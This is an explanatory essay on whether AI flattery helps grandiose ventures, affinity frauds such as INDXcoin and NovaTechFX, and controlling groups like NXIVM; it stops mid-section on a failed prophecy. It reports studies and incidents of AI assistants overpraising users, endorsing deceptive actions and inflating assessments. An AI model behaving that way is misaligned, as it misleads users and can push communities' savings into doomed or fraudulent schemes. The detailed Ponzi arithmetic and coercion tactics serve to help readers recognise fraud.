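# AI flattery, grandiose ventures and fraud within communities

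## What the question is and the terms it needs

Affinity fraud is investment fraud in which the perpetrator targets members of an identifiable group and belongs to that group, or pretends to. It depends on the trust members already have in one another. A church pastor in Washington State appeared in court in October 2026 on charges over a $13 million scheme, according to KIRO 7's *Pastor of Kirkland church indicted for wire fraud, money laundering* (2026). Prosecutors allege that when investors asked for their money back, the pastor invoked his position in the church and told them they were demonically possessed.

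Frauds of this kind, and some abusive religious and self-help groups, get as far as they do partly because nobody around a confident leader asks hard questions, or because the leader brushes off those who do. Many people now also take their plans to an AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions and drafts documents. Researchers have found that these assistants tend to agree with users too readily. The main question is whether this tendency weakens doubts that would otherwise have stopped a founder, a guru or a swindler. If it does, the next questions are what an assistant should say instead and which requests it should refuse.

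### Fraud and control in communities

The people who recommend an affinity fraud are often honest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in its investor brochure *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) that fraudsters often enlist respected leaders of the targeted group to promote the scheme, and that many of these leaders become "unwitting victims" themselves.

Many affinity frauds are also Ponzi schemes. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money and presents the payments as profit. A promoter who takes $10,000 from one church member and hands $1,000 of it to another as "this month's gains" is running one. According to the SEC's investor-education page *Ponzi Scheme*, such schemes need a constant flow of new money and tend to collapse when recruits run short or many investors cash out. Affinity fraud is defined by who the victims are and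 why they trusted the promoter, so a Ponzi scheme that targets strangers is not affinity fraud.

In a high-control group, leaders govern members' information, relationships, money and behaviour so tightly that members stand to lose a lot by dissenting or leaving. A commune whose founder holds everyone's wages and forbids contact with relatives who have left would qualify. A parish with a domineering priest would not qualify if members can contradict him and leave with their families and savings intact. A high-control group may want its members' loyalty and labour more than their money, so the harm at issue is wider than fraud.

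Grandiosity is a belief in one's own exceptional importance, ability or mission that goes well beyond the evidence. An amateur who concludes, after a month of practice trades, that he has found a pattern every bank has missed is being grandiose. The term covers everything from ordinary overconfidence to clinical delusion, but religious conviction alone does not qualify. A man who believes that God calls him to serve his neighbours is not necessarily grandiose, though he is if he believes that the calling guarantees him a trading profit.

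### Flattery and friction

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that the updated model would find a way to tell a user with a risky business idea that he was right. Training that rewards the answers users like is one cause of sycophancy.

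In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew attention to what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image, not merely a factual claim. A model can flatter a user while disagreeing with him, for example by telling a user who thinks he did something wrong that he did what was right for him. Flattery can also be written in measured language, which a test that checks only for exclamation marks and superlatives would miss. Stanford (2026) gave the example of a user who asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

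Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, the MIT researchers whose work LaMontagne describes, distinguish numerical sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of reassurance and tone. An assistant is numerically sycophantic if it raises its forecast of an app's returns because the founder hopes for high ones, and only verbally sycophantic if it keeps the forecast low but calls him a visionary. The inflated forecast is probably more dangerous for a community, because the founder can copy it into a prospectus. Raux and Zuo also doubt that sycophancy always does harm, since some people take advice better when it comes kindly, though kindness that leaves the assessment accurate falls outside the definition.

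Social friction is the doubts, questions, delays and refusals that a plan meets from other people before it goes ahead. A church treasurer creates it when she refuses to release funds until she has seen audited accounts. Myra Cheng, the lead author of the sycophancy study, told Stanford that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and added that such friction can be productive. Perry discussed the same theme in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published on the same day as the study. Both were referring to personal relationships. Friction could plausibly be productive for ventures too, but that claim needs its own evidence, particularly since friction also stops good plans.

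### A congregation and a trading app

Suppose a respected lay leader of a congregation believes God has given him an idea for a trading app that invests its users' money automatically. He has no background in finance. He wants members to put in their savings but has not taken any money yet. He describes the idea to an AI assistant and asks what it thinks.

A real couple came close to this. In Type Investigations' *God told them to sell crypto. Their investors lost everything* (2026), Eli and Kaitlyn Regalado of Colorado recount how they came to believe that God wanted them to sell cryptocurrency to fellow Christians, and later to launch their own coin. More than 500 people gave them over $3 million before the project collapsed in 2023. A civil court has ruled against them, and they are appealing. They also face criminal charges and deny any wrongdoing. Their case shows something about doubt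 and belief, but it isn't evidence of AI flattery because, as far as the reporting shows, they used ChatGPT during the venture to look up things like what a blockchain is.

### The hypothesis, link by link

The claim that flattery helps bad ventures along is really a chain of four claims:

1. The assistant praises the plan more than the evidence warrants.
2. The user becomes more confident in the plan.
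3. The user consults fewer people about it, or heeds them less.
4. More bad ventures reach a community's money or loyalty.

A researcher can test for overpraise by showing the leader's plan to an assistant and to people who know trading and securities law, then comparing their verdicts. The researcher can also submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant agrees with the experts and gives the same verdict whoever owns the plan, the chain from flattery to fraud fails at its first step. In a related study, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of online posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions that included deception and forgery. But the posts concerned quarrels and personal conduct,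 and the models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the figures don't show how current assistants would judge investment plans.

Testing whether flattery raises founders' confidence requires a randomised trial in which founders receive either a flattering or a plain assessment and then state their odds of success or, better, stake their own money. Equal odds in both groups would count against the link. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar trial on personal conflicts. About 800 participants discussed a real quarrel in an eight-turn chat, and those who had the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Over three weeks, participants with a sycophantic assistant felt no more certain of their views than those with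 a neutral one, though they felt more certain than those whose assistant argued back. They also did not rate themselves more favorably against the average person.

The two teams measured different things, so their results do not directly conflict. One reading is that the gain in confidence comes more from the absence of challenge than from the praise. If so, designing the assistant to be neutral instead of complimentary might leave the lay leader about as sure of his app as before.

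Whether he then listens to fewer people is a question about behaviour, best answered by counting the advisers he spoke to and the objections that changed the plan. None of these studies includes such a count. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough, though the effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the end of the three-week study, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Yet they spent no less time with other people than users of the neutral assistant did. If flattered founders consult as widely as anyone else and revise their plans as often, then flattery does not make them listen less. It could even have the opposite effect, since a leader fresh from praise may show his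 plan to more people, some of whom will spot what is wrong with it.

Harm to communities is the hardest part of the claim to establish, because the outcome is rare and there is seldom anything to compare it with. Chat logs in a court case might show that a founder was about to give up until an assistant persuaded him to continue. A higher rate of ruinous ventures among users of sycophantic assistants would also support the claim, provided the researchers accounted for the likelihood that overconfident people seek out flattery. Evidence that such founders go ahead whatever anyone tells them, or that community members are too cautious to hand over their money, would count against it.

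The Regalados' story lends the sceptic some support. Lawyers warned Eli Regalado that the coin might count as a security, which would have made the sales illegal. An investor who worked as a financial consultant called the project "seriously undercapitalized". A crypto influencer who advised the couple says he warned them repeatedly that they needed hundreds of millions of dollars behind the coin, and Kaitlyn objected to the launch date. The venture went ahead anyway, without any chatbot's praise. If human doubt has so little effect on some leaders, removing it changes little for them. But reporters write about the schemes that went ahead. A man whose wife talked him out of his plan leaves no court file, and a flattering assistant might have persuaded someone like him to go through with it.

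Weak links could still matter because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, small effects on individuals can add up across hundreds of millions of users. The harm can multiply further in a congregation, where one leader's misplaced confidence can cost several hundred households their savings.

### Three kinds of user

The same praise from an AI may affect people differently, even when they type the same words. A sincere optimist believes in his plan but has misjudged it. He would change course if someone showed him why, so a frank assessment may be all the help he needs. The chain fits him best because praise removes a reason to check the plan.

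When a person is losing touch with reality, evidence no longer changes his belief. Praise can then contribute to a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot together build up a false belief turn by turn. A list of the app's commercial weaknesses may do little for him. He needs other people around him, and perhaps a doctor, more than market analysis. Flattery is a danger to other people too. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI and did not find them.

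A deliberate deceiver knows that his story is false. Praise cannot mislead him about the plan and candour tells him nothing new, so what matters is the help he gets, such as a convincing brochure. US prosecutors allege that Francier Obando Pinillo, a former pastor in Pasco, Washington, was such a deceiver. According to their announcement, quoted by SC Media, he told his congregation that the idea for a crypto business, Solano Fi, had come to him in a dream, and he promised that money put into it was safe. Cary's *Eastern WA pastor accused of bilking $5.9M from churchgoers* reports on a federal lawsuit alleging that he guaranteed monthly returns as high as 40% and never made the promised trades. Prosecutors later argued that he kept soliciting money after his release, according to MinistryWatch's *Alleged Crypto Scam Pastor Jailed for Violating Release Terms*. These are allegations, but the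 pitch they describe, including the dream and the congregation, could match the sincere lay leader's opening message almost word for word. An assistant therefore cannot sort users by how they introduce themselves, and their later requests are a better guide.

A sincere optimist can also turn into a deceiver without ever deciding to, once the venture starts failing and he begins to cover it up. Type Investigations describes several steps of this sort. After the lawyers' warnings in the summer of 2022, the Regalados prayed with a group of advisers and kept selling. They found an attorney who wrote that the coin fell outside securities law, but Eli later admitted in court that he had not told the attorney that buyers wanted to make money. The coin's blockchain scored 0 out of 10 on one security audit and 5.4 on a second, and Eli announced that they had "passed with flying colors". By April 2023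 investors were pressing him for a way to cash out. "Let's get these people off our back," he told Kaitlyn, and they opened an exchange with $30,000 to pay sellers, although cashing out every coin would have taken more than $300 million.

The judge in the civil case found that the couple had misled investors about the coin's value and risks and about where the money went. Whether they meant to is still in dispute. Jose and Debbie Bonilla, who put $70,000 of retirement savings into the coin, disagree with each other. Jose calls the defendants' actions "totally intentional", while Debbie thinks they "got in way over their heads". Both may be partly right, since a person can sincerely believe in his mission and still misstate the accounts.

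The lay leader could go the same way. If members ask to withdraw and he pays them out of new members' deposits, calling it profit, his app has become a Ponzi scheme, whatever he intended at the start. By then he will have moved from asking the assistant whether the app is a good idea to asking for help wording a notice that withdrawals are on hold for maintenance.

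## How to recognise investment fraud that runs on shared identity

Most of the money has usually gone by the time an organiser blames maintenance for missing withdrawals. Preventing the losses means recognising the scheme earlier, while it still looks like a neighbour's good idea. The lay leader's trading app illustrates the usual steps, though real schemes skip some of them or run several at once.

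### From introduction to collapse

The lay leader offers the investment over coffee after a service. Because his listeners have worshipped with him for years, they don't ask whether he is licensed to sell it or what he has managed before, as a careful buyer would ask a stranger. Looking him up in a regulator's register would feel like an insult. An observer might notice that he talks at length about his calling but hardly mentions how the app would earn a profit.

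Then a respected member invests and tells others. They assume he has done due diligence, meaning that he has inspected the accounts and contracts as a professional investor would. Jose and Debbie Bonilla heard about INDXcoin, the Regalados' cryptocurrency, from a minister and his wife, friends who had invested in it. "We just trusted that their judgment was good," Jose told Type Investigations. The friends may have known no more than the Bonillas did. It is worth asking any endorser what he has examined and whether anyone pays him for introductions.

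If the first "profits" arrive on time, members stop wanting audited accounts, but a payment proves only that the organiser had cash that day. Figures that come only from the organiser are a warning sign, and a stronger one if they never dip.

Members who have been paid tell their friends, and what they say about their own payments is true. Ten such reports are little better evidence than one, because all the money comes from the same man, but to a newcomer they feel like ten independent opinions. Visible clues at this stage include recruiting bonuses and members who can describe their payments in detail but not the trades behind them.

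When payments are late, investors would normally complain to regulators or the police. In a close community, a complaint can look like betrayal, and a member who still hopes to recover her money has a reason to keep the organiser out of court. Some leaders add spiritual pressure. According to the Colorado Securities Commissioner's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), the Regalados answered questions on their investors' forum with appeals to faith and removed numerous complaints from it. Regular readers of the forum could have noticed that complaints were disappearing.

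The scheme collapses when members try to withdraw more money than the organiser has. Customers of an ordinary broker would treat a blocked withdrawal as an emergency, but people who know the organiser accept his explanation, and often a second one. An observer can write down the explanations with their dates and check whether they are consistent.

### What each recruit adds and owes

Suppose twenty members of the congregation put in $10,000 each, and the lay leader promises them 5% a month. He spends a quarter of the $200,000 on himself, and the app earns nothing. He owes the members $10,000 a month in total, so the remaining $150,000 lasts 15 months if nobody joins and nobody asks for the original stake back. During that time each member receives $500 a month and has no obvious reason to complain.

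When a new recruit invests $10,000, the leader takes a quarter and $7,500 goes into the fund. The leader then owes the recruit $500 every month, so the recruit's money covers the recruit's own payments for 15 months. It helps the older members only because it arrives before those payments fall due. If one person joins just after the tenth payment, when $50,000 is left, the fund lasts about five and a half more months instead of five. If twenty people join at that point, it lasts ten more months.

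| | Nobody joins | Twenty recruits join after month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Members pay in | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Leader spends | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Money runs out after | month 15 | month 20 |
| Each founding member | receives $7,500, loses $2,500 | receives $10,000, loses nothing |
| Each later recruit | – | receives $5,000, loses $5,000 |

The founding members get their whole stake back when the recruits join. They could then sincerely say that the app pays, and the people they persuaded would bear the entire loss.

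To keep the cash from shrinking, the leader needs membership to grow by a fifteenth every month. That takes only one or two recruits in the first month, but the original twenty members must become about 43 after a year, 94 after two and 204 after three. At that rate, everyone in a congregation of 300 will have joined after roughly three and a half years, and the leader will have to recruit from another church.

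He can also make the money last longer by persuading members to reinvest. If all twenty leave their gains in the app, no cash goes out, and after a year their statements add up to about $359,000 while the fund still holds $150,000. An organiser who has no profits to pay out therefore has a reason to praise members who "let it grow".

### INDXcoin

Before they turned to crypto, the Regalados ran a marketing firm that specialised in crowdfunding. Its income fell sharply in 2020, and Eli owed more than $160,000 in unpaid tax. They told Type Investigations that in October 2021 they sent their last $2,718.44 to a televangelist's ministry, believing that God would return it a hundredfold. Two weeks later, by their own testimony, relatives gave them a supply of Sumcoin, a little-known coin, which they believed was worth around $2 million. They began selling it to other Christians and took in more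 than $260,000 in February 2022 alone. They told buyers that Sumcoin would soon trade on exchanges. When its founder told them he did not plan to list it on mainstream exchanges, they created INDXcoin and gave it to those buyers instead.

A share index fund owns the shares in its index, so it can sell them to pay investors who leave. INDXcoin had only a formula, which set a price from the value of the hundred largest cryptocurrencies. The Regalados typically charged about $1.50 a coin, while their buyers believed each was worth $10 or more. The couple said 30 million coins were in circulation, so the Colorado Securities Commissioner calculated that they needed $300 million in assets, compared with a reserve of at most $30,000.

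Buyers expected to profit by selling at a higher price, so there were no monthly payouts to reassure them, and the commissioner did not accuse the Regalados of running a Ponzi scheme. The price shown on the couple's exchange had much the same effect as payouts. When the exchange opened in April 2023, it displayed a price about ten times what people had paid, and the Bonillas' $70,000 appeared as more than $716,000. Holders rushed to sell. The reserve ran out by the afternoon, another $100,000 soon ran out too, and the Regalados suspended sales the next day.

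In June they let each holder sell one coin a day, up to ten a month. At $1.50 each, $70,000 would have bought more than 46,000 coins, which would take nearly four centuries to sell at ten a month. They stopped sales again three days later. When Jose Bonilla kept asking for half his money, Eli wrote that there were "zero funds to do that".

The commissioner's staff traced about $1.27 million of the nearly $3.4 million in sales up to July 2023 to the couple or their personal spending. The couple also paid at least $374,000 in commissions, some of it to Eli, and transferred $290,000 to their own church, which met only online and had no employees besides them. The commissioner alleged that they did not tell investors about the commissions or the personal spending. At trial, a state forensic accountant said that more than $1.3 million was spent on things unrelated to the business (Denver Gazette,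 2025).

Judge Heidi Kutcher found the couple liable for securities fraud on September 12, 2025. She ordered them to repay nearly $3.4 million and barred them from private securities deals in Colorado for twenty years, according to Westword's *Denver Pastor and Wife Ordered to Pay $3.4 Million to Crypto Scam*. Their appeal and the criminal case were both still pending in September 2026. The criminal case consists of twenty counts of theft, nineteen of securities fraud and one under Colorado's organised crime law.

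Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a planned fraud. The Regalados gave away their last savings before they had anything to sell. Eli disclosed his criminal record and his inexperience with crypto in a video for prospective buyers. In his journal from the summer of 2022, he panicked that he might have sold the coin illegally to more than a hundred people. But the journal also shows that he knew about the problem, and he kept selling.

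He even told investors about the legal warnings, writing on their forum in May 2023 that experts considered the coin a security, "but God says, 'No, it's a utility coin'". A utility coin is one that people buy to use a service and not for profit. His faith gave him a reason to overrule the experts. At the exchange's launch he asked viewers what would happen if he got this wrong, and answered, "It's not on me, it's on Him." Someone who thinks God has guaranteed the outcome may see little reason to mention an empty reserve or a failed audit, but his investors needed those facts to decide whether to share his confidence.

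Sincerity and deception probably mixed in this way in the Regalados' case, though nobody can be sure from outside. Tung Chan, the securities commissioner, said she could not speak to whether Eli had heard from God. She told Type Investigations that even if the couple meant well, they "lied and omitted key things". Similarly, an observer, or an assistant that reads only what a user types, cannot test a revelation but can ask how much money is in the reserve.

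### NovaTechFX

NovaTechFX was far larger. Between 2019 and 2023, its founders, Cynthia and Eddy Petion, took in crypto worth more than $650 million from over 200,000 investors, many of them Haitian-American, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024). A judge eventually let the SEC notify the couple of its suit through WhatsApp and a website, as BehindMLM's *NovaTech FX's Petions not in Dubai, SEC claims* (2026) reports. On March 10, 2026, the court clerk entered a default against the couple and their company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Clerk's Default* (2026) records only that they failed to respond and is not a judgment, so what follows are the SEC's allegations.

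NovaTech told investors that its experts would trade their crypto and share the profits every week. From October 2020 to November 2022 it reported an average gain of 3.18% a week, with no losing weeks. At that rate $1,000 grows to about $5,100 in a year. One promoter, James Corbett, told prospective investors they could turn $1,000 into $5,410. The SEC alleges that NovaTech traded only a small fraction of the deposits and lost about $18 million doing so. Cynthia Petion typed in the weekly percentage by hand, and the software that credited investors' accounts had no link to any trading system.

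Petion called herself "The Reverend CEO" and described NovaTech's founding as "God's vision". Another promoter, Martin Zizi, held weekly online meetings in English and Haitian Creole, some to attract investors and others to train recruiters. He signed up at least 30 investors himself, and as they and their recruits brought in others, his network grew to between 120,000 and 140,000 people. NovaTech paid a recruiter between 1% and 5% of each direct recruit's investment, plus smaller cuts from people up to nine levels further down. A promoter whose network reached $100 million also earned a $100,000 bonus. Reinvested "profits" counted towards the $100 million, so promoters had a reason to discourage withdrawals.

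In January 2021 a prospective investor asked Corbett by email how anyone could know that NovaTech really traded and was not just "using new money to pay old". Corbett testified that he heard this question "quite frequently", and that he regularly asked Petion for more information about the trading but she refused to provide it. Two years after the email, he told a YouTube interviewer that NovaTech was not a Ponzi scheme, saying "I know these people."

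Official warnings were little more effective. Regulators in British Columbia and Alberta issued fraud warnings in October 2022, and in November California's regulator found that the Petions had broken state securities law. Promoters dismissed the California order because the online copy had no signature. The regulator posts all such orders unsigned so that nobody can copy the signatures. Zizi testified that he advised Californians to get around the order by forming a company in Wyoming.

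NovaTech's explanations for late withdrawals kept changing. In October 2022 it blamed its payment processor, and in January 2023 it blamed high volumes and new systems. In February it froze withdrawals from investors' main accounts for 60 days, blaming regulatory changes and the number of people withdrawing money. It closed its US operations in May, and most investors could not recover their money.

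New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the Petions in June 2024 and put the deposits at $1 billion, according to Religion Unplugged's *$1 Billion Crypto Scam Targeted Christian Immigrants*. James alleges that nearly three-quarters of the money went to earlier investors as "profits". She also alleges that Cynthia Petion privately called herself the "Zookeeper" and mocked the investors as a "cult" where "they just agree with everything you say". If so, Petion was much closer to a deliberate deceiver than the Regalados appear to have been, though she talked about God in public much as they did.

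Zizi settled part of the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to a $100,000 penalty, subject to court approval, according to the SEC's *NovaTech Ltd., et al* (2024). BehindMLM's *NovaTech FX & Petions fined $110 million by Maryland* reports that Maryland's securities commissioner imposed the penalty in July 2025 on the Petions and their companies, who had not responded to an earlier order. An Ontario tribunal had ordered Cynthia Petion and NovaTech to pay $2.5 million in December 2024.

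### Signs an outsider can check

Investigators needed subpoenaed bank records to trace the Regalados' spending, and NovaTech's former technology chief gave them documents and information. Buyers and investors could see other evidence themselves. INDXcoin's sales agreement told people to send sums under $5,000 to Eli's personal account on Venmo, a payment app, and larger sums to his marketing company's bank account. NovaTech showed investors its unbroken run of gains, and they could have calculated what it implied.

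Religious language is a poor warning sign by itself. Suppose that 1,000 investment offers circulate in congregations, that 20 are fraudulent, and that all 20 invoke God. If half of the 980 honest offers also invoke God, only 20 of the 510 offers that do so are frauds, or about 4%. An assistant that treated religious language as suspicious would therefore mostly accuse honest people. Now suppose that 15 of the frauds and 10 of the honest offers guarantee a high return. Then 60% of the offers with a guarantee are frauds.

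Even the better signs can have innocent explanations, so it helps to know what evidence would settle the matter.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| High profits that never dip | Some loans pay a fixed rate, though usually a far lower one | Statements sent directly by the bank or broker that holds the assets |
| No registration | The law exempts some offers | The exemption filing, or confirmation from the regulator |
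| Payment to a personal account | The founder has not set up the business properly yet | A separate account with a second signatory, before anyone pays |
| An audit that the seller praises but does not show | The audit really did go well | The full report, from the auditor |
| Bonuses for bringing in friends | Honest firms pay referral fees too | A written list of fees, and proof of income other than new deposits |
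| Withdrawals on hold | Software does fail | The cash available today and the total that members could claim |

A successful test withdrawal proves little, because a Ponzi scheme pays on time until it runs out of money. Comparing the cash a scheme holds with what it owes investors is more revealing. Ten months into the congregation's scheme, when every member is still getting $500 a month, this comparison would show that the leader holds $50,000 against members' stakes of $200,000.

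### What prosecuted cases leave out

Regulators have continued to win cases of this kind in 2026. Mora (2026) reports in *Texas Court Hits 17 CryptoFX Agents With Penalties Over $300M Ponzi Scheme* that a federal judge in Houston entered a default judgment against 17 former sales agents of CryptoFX. The SEC alleges that they worked as unregistered brokers in a Ponzi scheme targeting Latino investors. In March the CFTC (2026), which regulates US futures trading, announced a default judgment of more than $2.4 million against two New York companies over a currency-trading fraud on Korean speakers. A default judgment usually means that the defendants did not contest the case, so no trial has tested the regulator's claims. In July a court modified its final judgment against Evarist Amah, who raised about $698,000 from fellow members of his religion by misleading them, according to the SEC's *Evarist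 C. Amah* (2026).

These cases do not show how common affinity fraud is. A scheme normally reaches court only after somebody complains or it runs out of money, and then only if a regulator thinks it worth pursuing. Large, well-documented schemes are more likely to get that far than small ones that a congregation settles quietly, or those whose victims are too ashamed or too loyal to report them. Because affinity fraud relies partly on pressure not to report it, many cases may well never reach court.

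The number of prosecutions also depends on policy. The US Justice Department disbanded its crypto-crime unit in 2025, and the SEC has dropped or retreated from most of its active lawsuits against crypto firms, Type Investigations reports. A later fall in prosecutions would not mean that fraud had fallen. Loss totals are too broad to measure fraud within communities. Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses from crypto investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, but that figure includes fraud by strangers. Type Investigations interviewed 20 INDXcoin investors, and almost all of them had learned of it through someone they already trusted, such as a relative or a minister. These interviews help explain how INDXcoin spread, but they cannot be used to estimate how many similar schemes exist.

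Academic research has to rely on much the same cases. Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire based *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (2015) on schemes that the SEC had prosecuted. Such a sample can show how detected schemes differ, but not how many went undetected.

Court records also leave out harm to people who never invested. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker found that after Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, residents of communities with many of his victims withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into banks. In *The Thin Line Between Love and Hate* (2003), the law professor Lisa Fairfax argued that the law should treat affinity fraud as a hate crime because the perpetrator picks victims by the group they belong to.

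## How to recognise a group under a leader's control

The victim of an affinity fraud loses savings but usually keeps her job, home and friendships. The leader of a high-control group has power over all of these parts of a member's life, whether he wants her investment, unpaid work, sex or just obedience.

### How special status becomes control

Suppose the lay leader's trading app has failed, but forty members of the congregation still believe in his calling. He now tells them that God guides him about their lives as well as the markets. Anyone could check his claim about the markets against the app's results, but there is no way to check the new claim, and a member who disagrees with him about where to live seems to be disagreeing with God.

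The leader asks for very little at first. Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former cult member, runs an organisation called Freedom of Mind. Its *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control Handout* (2024) describes a common opening as "love bombing", a rush of affection and grand promises, after which control arrives "one small step at a time". The lay leader might start with a weekly supper, then propose a weekend retreat, then a month without outside news, and then a shared house. A member who objects to the shared house has to explain to herself why she accepted the month without news.

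Once the members live together, the leader discourages visits from relatives who ask about money. He pairs members up to confess their doubts and has each partner report to him. Members soon learn to keep their doubts to themselves, so each one sees thirty-nine others who appear to have none. When a plan fails, he blames their weak faith, so they try harder.

A leader may also employ the group's members. If he gives a member a bed and $200 a month, she would need fifteen months' pay to cover $3,000 for a deposit and first month's rent elsewhere. Lack of money alone could keep her in the house, whatever she believes.

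### NXIVM

NXIVM, pronounced "NEX-ee-um", was based in Albany, New York, and sold self-improvement courses. Its founder, Keith Raniere, had run a multilevel marketing company that closed after a 1997 settlement with New York's attorney general. He started the first NXIVM business about a year later. FBI agent Michael Lever described how the organisation worked in a sworn *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Arrest Warrant* (2018), written before the evidence had been tested at trial.

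NXIVM students called Raniere "Vanguard". A five-day workshop could cost $5,000, and students earned coloured sashes by taking more courses and recruiting others. Many fell into debt. Some worked for NXIVM to pay it off, but they had to keep taking courses, so the debt often grew. Former members allege in a civil suit that NXIVM kept changing its requirements and graded most students as failures who needed further training. More than 16,000 people took the courses and fewer than 100 earned any income from the business, according to Kohn Swift's *Edmondson Complaint* (2022).

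Around 2015 a secret society called DOS formed inside NXIVM. Its recruiters approached women who were going through a hard time, and the U.S. Department of Justice says they promised a women-only group that would empower its members. To hear more, a woman had to hand over "collateral", such as explicit photographs or letters making damaging accusations against her family. She learned only afterwards that DOS consisted of "masters" and "slaves", and nobody told her that Raniere was at the top. If she hesitated, the recruiter often told her that this showed why she needed DOS.

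Members had to give more collateral to join, and most later discovered that they had to add to it every month. They kept doing so partly because they feared that what they had already given would be released. They had received only a description of the group in exchange for the first photograph, but handing it over made every later demand harder to refuse.

Masters made their slaves run unpaid errands, follow near-starvation diets and do drills in which they had to answer text messages at any hour of the night. Some ordered them to have sex with Raniere. Masters branded many of the women with a symbol that supposedly stood for the four elements but contained his initials. Prosecutors presented evidence that he expected each master to receive about 40 hours of work a week from her slaves, Law & Crime reports. A master could be punished if her slaves failed, so the women had reason to police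 one another.

A jury convicted Raniere on every count in June 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*NXIVM Leader Keith Raniere Sentenced to 120 Years in Prison*). Outside DOS, Raniere and his associates had also kept a woman called Daniela in a room for nearly two years and threatened to send her to Mexico without identity papers if she left.

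On appeal, Raniere argued that Nicole, a DOS member, had merely done favours and had agreed to them by joining. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Raniere* (2022) rejected both arguments. The judges held that although Nicole had joined willingly, she had not consented to everything that came later, when she feared her collateral would be released. The court rejected further appeals in October 2025. In Sullivan and Blum's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Raniere's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to consider allegations that government agents fabricated and planted evidence.

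### What Lifton, Lalich and Hassan add

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described eight features of the environment where this happened. The most basic is control of communication, according to the chapter text that Apologetics Index reprints. Rollins College's *Dr. Robert J. Lifton's Eight Criteria for Thought Control* adds that this control eventually leads people to censor their own thoughts.

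| Lifton's criterion | Meaning | Nearest match in Lever's account of NXIVM |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group limits what members hear and say | Non-disclosure agreements, and a ban on discussing sexual relationships with Raniere |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that look spontaneous or inspired | The brand with a false meaning |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for an impossible standard | DOS's aim of eradicating women's "weaknesses" |
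| Cult of confession | Members must expose their faults to the group | Damaging stories as collateral |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question | A "new ethical understanding" for humanity |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases replace thought | "Acts of care" for unpaid chores |
| Doctrine over person | The teaching outranks a member's own experience | Hesitation as proof of weakness |
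| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who counts as a worthy person | Legal threats against women who left |

Some of these matches are loose. Threatening people who leave is not quite the same as denying their worth, and many harmless courses claim a new understanding of ethics. Someone looking for all eight features could probably find traces of them in a strict boarding school, so it matters how strong each one is. In *How Cults Manipulate a Person's Thinking and Behavior*, the sociologist Janja Lalich treats them as a scale and explains that the more of Lifton's themes a group shows, the more restrictive it is.

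Lalich's concept of "bounded choice" is meant to explain why people choose to stay in the surroundings Lifton described. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) names four interacting parts: a charismatic leader's authority, an all-embracing belief system, a system of control that works through rules, and a system of influence that works through other members' example. Together they produce what she called a "self-sealing system", which shuts out contrary evidence.

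A member of such a group can think carefully and still consider only the options that the group's beliefs allow. If a woman in the lay leader's house is offered a job in another city, she may see a choice between staying and betraying God, and hardly consider the salary. Collateral that the group holds against a member is a cruder means of control, because it would frighten even someone who no longer believed.

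Hassan's BITE model is the most practical framework. It sorts methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion, so an observer can record sleepless nights and diets, which have no obvious place in Lifton's list. No group needs to use every method, but Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023) treats some as universal, including deception and teaching members to distrust critics or to fear leaving.

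*The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2021) offers its model to courts as a tool for judging undue influence, but the survey evidence behind it is thin. As Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework Into Practice* acknowledges, Hassan relied on a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, most of whom had grown up as Mormons or Jehovah's Witnesses. This sample cannot show how often the model would misjudge an ordinary congregation.

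### When a prophecy fails

If a group can shut out evidence, a failed prediction should do it little harm. The most famous support for this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. When neither came, she announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light.

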